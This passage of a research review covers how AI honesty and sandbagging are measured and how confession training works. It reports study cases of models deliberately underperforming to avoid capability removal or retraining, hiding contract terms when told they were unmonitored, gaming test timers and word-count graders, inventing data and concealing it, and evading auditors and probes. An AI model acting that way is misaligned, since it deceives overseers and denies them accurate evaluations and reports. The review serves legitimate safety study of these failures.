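The first three models were about equally accurate, but Gemini 2.5 Flash contradicted its earlier answer about half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 rarely did. The larger Llama model scored higher on knowledge than the smaller one but was no more honest. These are 2025 models, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the results show that a test of knowledge can't substitute for a test of honesty.

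The honesty score has two limits. It leaves out unclear answers, so a model that often avoids the question is judged only on its clear answers. It also treats the neutral answer as the model's real belief, so a model that gave the same false answer both times would be counted as honest but mistaken.

### When a high score has consequences

Studies of sandbagging differ in how much they push the model to underperform. Some tell it to, others give it a goal that a high score would threaten, and a few look for models that underperform unprompted. A high rate of sandbagging therefore means something different in each kind of study.

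Experiments that tell a model to underperform show only that it can do so. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B 1,000 questions from WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge described earlier. The model answered 58.6% correctly under normal instructions and 15.6% when told to do badly. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The much lower score of 15.6% suggests that the model recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

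*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes another sign of instructed underperformance. When researchers told Llama 3 8B to do badly, 58% of its answers fell on two of the option positions. An evaluator can look for a pattern like this without knowing the model's true ability, but the evidence comes from one small model following an instruction.

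To learn whether consequences matter, researchers need to change only the stated consequence. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* didn't do this, because the prompt that threatened deletion also allowed the model to answer incorrectly and pointed out a wrong answer.

*Propensities Please* came closer. It gave a model, Kimi K2.6, ordinary data-analysis questions, either alone or with a note that presented the question as part of a dangerous-capability test and warned that a high score would lead to the removal of abilities. The model never sandbagged without the note, but with it, the model deliberately gave wrong answers to 43% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

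After the researchers trained the model on the synthetic documents described earlier, it sandbagged on 96% of questions with the note and still on none without it. Training also raised the rate from 47% to 86% when the researchers changed details of the scenario or the note, so the model hadn't just learned to react to one phrase.

An analysis of the model's written reasoning suggests why the rate rose.

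| What the reasoning indicated, and what the model did | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted the note, answered properly | 47% | 0% |
| Doubted the note, sandbagged | 3% | 1% |
| Believed the note, answered properly | 2% | 1% |
| Believed the note, sandbagged | 40% | 95% |
| Neither clearly, answered properly | 8% | 3% |

When the model accepted the note in its reasoning, it sandbagged about 95% of the time before the training and 99% afterwards. The training therefore seems to have changed how often the model believed the threat, but hardly changed how it acted when it did. An evaluator who uses an unconvincing threat may find little sandbagging and wrongly conclude that consequences don't affect the model.

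The model's instructions were to underperform covertly, and the note added that it needed a low score. The 96% rate therefore comes from a model following instructions that it had come to believe applied.

A cleaner experiment would add one sentence about the consequence and no advice on how to respond. It would also allow for ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model answers 800 questions correctly, and researchers ask them all again. With the original wording, it gets 80 wrong by chance. With a warning that a high score will lead to restrictions, it gets 240 wrong. The warning accounts for the extra 160 errors, or 20% of the questions, rather than all 240, or 30%. A third version with a neutral sentence of the same length would show whether the extra text was merely distracting.

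Evidence of unprompted sandbagging is thinner. *Option-Order Randomisation* cites 2024 research in which some frontier models strategically underperformed without being told to, though the scenarios were designed to provoke scheming. Before its experiments, *Propensities Please* looked for models that hid bad behaviour when they thought someone was watching. It put 13 open-weight models in situations involving threats such as decommissioning or restriction, and none reliably behaved this way. Most either refused to misbehave, citing honesty, or misbehaved while acknowledging that they were being tested.

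That is some reassurance about those 13 models, but the tests covered misbehaviour in general rather than underperformance specifically. The researchers also relied on written reasoning to identify the models' motives, and they did not test Anthropic's or OpenAI's most capable models.

### List experiments on models

*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) ran list experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5, asking each model only how many statements on a list it agreed with. The basic list had two true statements, such as "Dolphins are mammals", and two false ones, such as "The Earth is flat". Other versions added a statement that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". Chupilkin ran each version 100 times on each model and also asked the models directly about the added statements.

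| Model | Approved in the list experiment | Approved in direct yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All four | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | All four | Mass surveillance |
| GPT-5 | Mass surveillance | Mass surveillance |

"Approved" here means the estimated rate of agreement was clearly above zero, not that the model agreed every time. When Chupilkin asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, only Gemini and GPT-5 scored above 50, and only for mass surveillance.

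Chupilkin interprets the gap for Claude and Gemini as a sign of concealed approval. That would be a natural reading in a survey of people, where the list hides each person's answer, but it is unclear what the list hides here. Any model that knows basic facts will agree with exactly two of the original four statements, so a count of three reveals that it also agrees with the sensitive one. A list like this wouldn't protect a human respondent either. Even a well-designed list would reveal the model's overall rate of agreement, because all 100 answers come from the same model, and that rate is the only thing it could have been concealing.

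A simpler possible explanation is that developers trained the model to reject torture when asked about it directly, and that this training didn't affect how it counts statements. The model's answers would then be inconsistent, but neither would necessarily be its "real" view. The list also places the sensitive statement among factual ones, so the model may read "can sometimes be justified" as a factual claim that justifications exist, while a direct question sounds more like a request for endorsement.

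Chupilkin's one control, the statement "The Sun rises in the West", didn't raise the count, so the models weren't simply reporting a higher number for a longer list. But an obviously false statement doesn't test how they treat debatable ones. A better control would be a debatable but harmless claim, such as "Breaking a promise can sometimes be justified". If the models also agreed with that more often in a list than when asked directly, the list format would explain at least part of the gap.

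Chupilkin describes the results as tendencies that may affect a model's output in some situations, and warns against treating them as fundamental beliefs. Researchers could test whether these tendencies do affect output. If Claude's count reflects real approval of surveillance, Claude should be more willing to help with surveillance tasks than its direct answers suggest. Until someone shows this, the list experiment is better evidence of inconsistency than of concealment.

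### How well auditors detect sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* is the most informative test of outside checks, because the organisers knew the right answers. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests. The other had to identify the underperforming models, first in a practice game and then in a harder one with different models.

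| Stage | Time allowed | Main methods | Sandbagging models caught | Normal models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice game | 40 person-hours | Reading transcripts, varying prompts | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final game, first phase | 160 person-hours | The same, plus reading activations | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final game, second phase | 80 more person-hours | Further training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

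In the final game, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Two of the five were sandbagging, so a model picked at random had a 40% chance of being one of them. Of the models the auditors flagged, only 25% in the first phase and 33% in the second were sandbagging, so a regulator acting on these verdicts would have done slightly better by picking models at random. Five models are too few to give reliable error rates, and the game's scoring rules encouraged the auditors to overstate their confidence.

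Many false alarms came from reading too much into ordinary mistakes. An AI agent that the auditors used to analyse transcripts judged a normal model suspicious partly because the model's score was almost exactly 50%. The auditors were also 95% confident that another normal model was sandbagging. It appeared to be larger than the small model they used as a trusted comparison, so they expected it to do better, but it behaved just like the small model.

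### Further training

The auditors' most successful check was to train each model briefly on a single correct answer from a stronger model and see how much its test score improved. A sandbagging model can already do the task, so one example may be enough to bring out that ability, while a model that lacks the ability should learn little from the example.

This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on the tests where they had been holding back. The auditors caught one of them this way. They ran out of time to try it on the relevant test for the other, but a later analysis found that its score would have risen by about 35 percentage points.

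Normal models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on a difficult science test, so the auditors continued to suspect it. The trusted comparison model also gained 10 points on a different test. A large improvement can also overstate how much a model was hiding. The model that would have gained about 35 points had been hiding only about 13.

Further training is therefore better at measuring ability than at detecting dishonesty. That may be enough for an evaluator, because a developer choosing safeguards needs to know what the model could do after someone tried hard to draw out its abilities, more than why it first scored low. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging while researchers look for better ways to detect it.

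To use this method, evaluators need permission to train the model and a correct answer to train it on. They should also use an example from each test that matters, because training on one test didn't always bring out ability on another. The researchers created the sandbagging themselves, and they warn that it may have been easier to remove than sandbagging a model develops on its own.

### Reading and changing activations

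A model's activations may contain information that its answer doesn't. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from known examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, and then apply to new activations. It scores how closely these resemble each kind.

Probes were arguably the auditors' best method in the first phase of the final game. They gave one sandbagging model clearly raised deception scores on many tests. This was the model the auditors missed, because they didn't trust the probes enough. Their caution was understandable, since the probes also reacted to harmless habits in a normal model. For the other sandbagging model, the probes failed a validation check, and the auditors rightly ignored them.

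A probe can also test whether a model distinguishes evaluations from real use. Nguyen and colleagues built one for Llama 3.3 70B. Given one evaluation prompt and one real prompt, the probe ranked them correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 58% for a method based on prompt length. The probe also classified most prompts from three of four existing deception tests as evaluations. This suggests that a model could treat those tests differently from real use, but it doesn't show that any model does so.

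Researchers can also change a model's activations, which is called steering, to see whether hidden ability returns. Nguyen and colleagues steered the model they had told to do badly, whose accuracy had dropped by 43 percentage points. The best steering they found recovered a quarter of the loss, which would raise accuracy from 15.6% to about 26%.

Steering may have produced even that gain by disrupting the model's attempt to avoid right answers, not by recovering knowledge. A model guessing at random would score 25%, which counts as recovering 22% of the loss. Steering a feature associated with Japanese emoticons, one of the more effective changes, also recovered about 22%. By contrast, adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83% of the loss, bringing accuracy to about 51%. Prompts worked much less well in the auditing game, where the underperformance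 came from training rather than an instruction.

### Comparing results across conditions

Evaluators can also compare a model's behaviour when it believes different things about the consequences. *Propensities Please* also uses synthetic documents for this. Most of its experiments trained models to believe notices saying that monitoring was off, then measured how much more often the models misbehaved when they saw one.

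In one experiment, the model acted as a sales assistant that could hide unfavourable contract terms from a customer. It was a version of GPT OSS 120B that Redwood Research had trained to seek rewards. When a notice said that no one would check its honesty, the model hid the terms in 9% of conversations before the document training and 33% afterwards. Without the notice, it hid them less than 1% of the time.

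This increase could be a false alarm if the documents had taught the model to be dishonest. To check this, the researchers gave the same training to the ordinary version of GPT OSS 120B, which hid the terms less than 1% of the time with or without the notice. After training on unrelated documents, the reward-seeking model hid the terms 16% of the time, which was not clearly different from the original 9%. These results suggest that the documents mostly revealed an existing tendency.

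The method was less precise in one set of coding tasks, where training another model to believe that monitoring was off also raised its rate of cheating when monitoring was on, from 3% to 32%. An evaluator should therefore report results with monitoring on and off, since a rise in both may mean that the training changed the model. Finding no difference doesn't show that the model behaves the same when unmonitored, because it may not have believed the documents.

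All these checks are harder to apply when nobody knows the right answer. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a dangerous ability from one that holds back effort on safety work, such as searching code for security flaws. If a model reports five flaws, a reviewer can't easily tell whether it found eight. An evaluator could plant ten known flaws in the code and count how many the model reports. If it reports only six, the evaluator can repeat the test after telling the model that its result will have a different consequence, or after training it further, to see whether it was able to find the other four.

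## Training models to report their own misconduct

Outsiders often struggle to detect a model's misconduct, so developers have also tried training models to report it themselves. OpenAI trains a model to follow its main answer with a confession, a separate statement of whether it broke its instructions or rules.

### How confession training works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a trial on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, then one of the company's most capable models. The training has four steps:

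1. The model answers a prompt, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message asks for a confession. The model lists every instruction, stated or implied, that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.
3. Another AI model grades the confession for completeness and accuracy.
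4. That grade trains only the confession. It doesn't raise or lower the score for the main answer.

According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI trained confessions 25% of the time, using different examples than for ordinary training.

To see why the separation matters, suppose a model has cheated on a programming task and its answer would earn 10 points. It earns 4 more if the confession grader accepts its account, which happens 90% of the time for an accurate confession and half the time for a false denial. If the developer combines the two rewards, the model loses the 10 points when an admission or a failed denial reveals the cheating. The table shows the average reward that would be used to train the confession.

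| What the confession says | One combined reward | Separate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the cheating | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Denies the cheating | 7 | 2 |

With a combined reward for the answer and the confession, a denial earns 14 points half the time and nothing otherwise, so training makes denials more common. If the two are rewarded separately, the main answer keeps its 10 points regardless of the confession, and admitting the cheating earns more than denying it.

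Separation works only if the grader accepts true admissions more often than false denials. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect that it usually will, because telling the truth is easier than constructing a convincing lie. A model that rigged a test can point to the code that did it, and the grader only has to check that code.

A developer could instead use a lie detector to help people score a model's main answers. *Avoiding AI Deception* points out that a lie that people like and the detector misses would still score higher than the truth. This training might therefore make the model better at fooling the detector.

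### How far it resembles an amnesty

Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, compared confession training to calling a tip line to incriminate yourself, where you "get the reward money, but you don't get any of the jail time" (interview quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*).

Confession training is closer to a safe harbour than to an amnesty, because it applies to every confession during training. But it is more generous than most schemes for people and companies. A model that confesses keeps the full reward for its cheating, whereas the EPA still collects what a company saved by breaking a rule, and the IRS amnesty collected unpaid tax.

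A company that expects leniency may break more rules. Confession training is designed to avoid this problem by not using the reward for confessing to train the main answer. The model has no direct incentive to cheat so that it can confess, but it also has no new incentive to stop cheating. In an example from Barak and colleagues, an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The trick earns five times as much reward on average, whether or not the model confesses afterwards.

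A promise of amnesty affects what people report only if they believe it. Training can change a model's confessions even if nobody tells the model that confessions are protected, because training depends on the scores the confessions actually receive. But the protection covers only the score for one answer, so the developer can still read the confessions and decide to retrain the model or delay its release.

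### Tests on GPT-5 Thinking

OpenAI tested the trained model on 12 evaluations, most of them designed to provoke misconduct. In one, the model had to write code that solved a maths problem in nanoseconds, which no code could do. It set the code's timer to zero, then explained this in its confession. In another, it had to answer ten simple maths questions after learning that the developers would wipe and retrain it if it scored above 50%. It deliberately got five wrong and confessed to that too.

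*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that in 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved. VentureBeat reports that the model was significantly more likely to admit misconduct in a confession than in its main answer.

Some of that difference comes from asking the question rather than from the training, since GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before OpenAI trained it to. In their January 2026 follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat better version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had failed to meet an objective and less likely to say it was unsure whether the misconduct had happened. When the model had behaved well, its confessions were mostly right already, and training changed little.

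The results seemed to get worse on a sandbagging evaluation. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a score that would block its release. An evaluator who read such a confession might mistake the wrong answers for ordinary errors.

It is unclear whether the training made the model more honest or only more thorough. The evaluations gave it reasons to misbehave but little reason to lie about it afterwards, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions in its confessions even before training. A stronger test would use situations in which the model gives false confessions before training.

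### What the 4.4% figure means

OpenAI reports an average "false negative" rate of 4.4% across its evaluations. This is the chance that the model misbehaves and doesn't confess, counted over all its answers, including those with no misconduct. The share of misconduct that it leaves unconfessed is higher:

share left unconfessed = unconfessed misconduct / all misconduct

A false negative rate of 4.4% of all answers would mean that the model left about 9% of its misconduct unconfessed if it misbehaved in half of its answers, and 44% if it misbehaved in only 10% of them.

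*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives the figures needed for this calculation on five evaluations of hallucination (a model presenting invented information as fact).

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

The model hallucinated in 42.1% of these answers. It hallucinated without confessing in 2.9% of all the answers, which is about 7% of its hallucinations. However, the reported outcomes add up to only 95.3% of the answers. If the missing answers were all unconfessed hallucinations, the model would have left about 16% of its hallucinations unconfessed.

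The model also confessed to hallucinations in about 21% of the answers that contained none. Because hallucinations were common in these evaluations, 78% of its confessions were still correct. But if 5% of answers contained a hallucination and the model confessed at the same rates, only 19% of its confessions would be correct. AI detectors have the same problem when AI use is rare.

Models differ in how often they confess falsely. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about four traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as promoting themselves and inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B confessed to each trait on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been accurate, since models can invent citations without being trained to. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a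 clearer case of false confession. A control model with no implanted fault produced a specific, alarming confession whose details depended largely on the question.

### A grader that the model could fool

OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader, to see whether it would learn to fool the grader in its confessions as well as its main answers. The task was to write text in which each sentence had a required number of words, for example alternating between 12 and 18. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to put the required number in brackets after a sentence even when the sentence was a different length.

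As training continued, the grader became worse at spotting main answers that broke the rule. The same weak grader scored the confessions, but they became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed nearly every time it had broken the rule.

Barak and colleagues attribute the difference to how easy confessions are to make and check. A grader that misses a wrong word count may still be able to confirm the error once the model reports it.

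This is the best evidence that confessions can stay honest while main answers get worse. But the researchers did not repeat the experiment without rewarding confessions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that reward. Word counts also have a definite right answer, unlike questions such as whether a report plays down a risk.

### What confessions can miss

A model cannot confess to misconduct it doesn't recognise. OpenAI found that almost all failures to confess happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is some evidence that the model rarely hides misconduct deliberately, but a user who relies on the mistaken answer still gets no warning.

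AI agents often describe a shortcut without treating it as misconduct. *BAITBENCH* (2026) examined 681 runs in which agents had exploited shortcuts that researchers had planted in machine-learning tasks. In 59% of the runs, the agent's own writing identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. In 43% of the runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. Such an agent might not confess if asked "Did you cheat?" OpenAI's format may work better because it makes the model compare its answer with each instruction, much as a good survey question describes an act without calling it an offence.

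Questions about a specific answer are also more useful than questions about what a model would generally do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models only a description of a situation and asked them to predict their own behaviour. When asked directly, the models made predictions that had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did, and they understated their harmful behaviour. Asking about AI assistants in general removed most of that understatement, but the answers were then informative mainly about AI assistants as a group, not the particular model.

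The confession grader also has to tell honest reports from false ones. Suppose the model in the payoff example hid its misconduct so well that the grader accepted a false denial 95% of the time. The denial would earn 3.8 points on average and the admission 3.6, so training would favour the denial even though the rewards were separate.

A commenter on the follow-up by Barak and colleagues raises a similar objection. A model might learn to write what a human checker would have concluded from easily measured evidence. If it then writes "this is fine", checking the confession is as hard as checking the main answer. The commenter still expects confession training to help with flagrant cheating, but much less with misconduct that people can't spot.

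Research on lie detection gives another reason to doubt that a grader will always know when a model is lying. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) describes training AI models to detect other models' lies. On cases unlike their training data, these detectors barely beat models that had only been told to look for lies. Grading a confession is easier when the model admits misconduct and supplies the evidence, but the grader faces the same difficulty when the model denies everything.

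Even an accurate confession comes after the misconduct. A company can respond by withholding the answer or sending it to a reviewer, but an agent may already have deleted a file. The developer may also be tempted to penalise the main answer for what the confession reveals, which would restore the combined reward and its incentive to conceal. ML Safety Newsletter warns that using confessions to train away bad behaviour selects for both well-behaved models and dishonest ones. It is safer to use confessions to fix the task, for example by preventing code from resetting its own timer.

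Barak and colleagues see confessions as a complement to reading a model's written reasoning. In many of their tests, a monitor did worse when it read the confession than when it read the reasoning, though some of those tests measured the influence of hints or biases instead of wrongdoing. Confessions may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. But they can still work if a model writes no reasoning or its reasoning becomes unreadable.

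### Other ways to train honest reports

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) used self-report fine-tuning. They trained a model on short conversations in which it answered a factual question, wrongly half the time, and then truthfully said whether its answer had been wrong. They later gave the model a secret objective and asked it about that objective. Its F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model hides a real objective or admits to one it doesn't have.

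The training has the serious side effect of teaching the model to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. When Chaurasia, Tan and Li applied the method to GPT-4.1 in 2026, the trained model gave wrong answers to 48% of the test questions that the original model had answered correctly.

Chaurasia and colleagues then replaced the supplied wrong answers with mistakes that GPT-4.1 had made on its own. This cut the error rate to 11% but made the honesty less robust. In one test, they attributed a correct or incorrect answer to the model, told it to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer had been truthful. The model trained on supplied errors confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the gap was only 5 points, about the same as for the original model.

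All three models had confessed reliably when nobody told them to defend the answer. A developer that tests only in that easy condition could therefore wrongly conclude that its training works. These results come from one model and mostly from one training run, but they suggest the original method is better suited to auditing a copy of a model than to training the version people use.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by putting the honest persona in an add-on to the model's weights. The developer switches the add-on off while the model writes its main answer, so training the persona cannot affect that answer. OpenAI's method trains the same weights for both, so it could in principle make the main answers worse.

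*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* found that training for honesty in general raised honesty from 27% to 65% across five test settings. Anthropic's researchers also trained a separate output reserved for honest statements, but this worked no better than making the ordinary assistant more honest. This casts some doubt on whether a separate confession is necessary, although OpenAI used a different kind of training.

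Agents can also report while still working. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to call a reporting tool when it covertly misbehaved. The training cut undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%.

A developer may be able to prevent some false claims by choosing better rewards. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to check, before training, whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support. It also offers a training schedule that avoids this. The paper tested both only on small models.

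### When a model can expect consequences

None of these experiments shows whether a model would keep confessing if it had reason to expect the developer to use its confessions to change it. In the maths test described above, the threat of retraining depended on the model's score, not on its confession. Chaurasia and colleagues told their models to conceal mistakes but attached no consequence to admitting them.

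Some models reason about their training. OpenAI describes an internal model that sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. In some cases it added warnings or disclosures with training in mind, and in others it asked the developers to exclude its outputs from training. The extra disclosures are encouraging, but a model that adds a disclosure because of its expected effect on training might omit another for the same reason.

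OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses cases in which the model reasoned about how it would be graded or rewarded. It acknowledges that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

*Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six incidents involving its models two weeks after publishing that card. In one, described by 李 in *当AI开始"撒谎"，OpenAI披露旗舰模型六起"异常行为*, a model couldn't find the data it needed, made up plausible historical values and hid this until someone asked directly. That case supports asking for a confession. In another, a model writing a summary added instructions to itself to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the user. A direct question may be less effective if the model has already received such an instruction.

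Researchers could test whether a model confesses less when it expects consequences. They would give it tasks with planted loopholes, so that they could tell when it cheated without relying on its confession. They would then ask for confessions under three conditions: telling the model nothing about how they will use its confessions, telling it that confessing will not affect it, and telling it that they will retrain it to remove whatever it admits. If the model confessed to 90% of its cheating in the first condition and 60% in the third, the expectation of retraining would probably explain the difference. If the rates were the same, the researchers would still need to check that the model had believed the warning.
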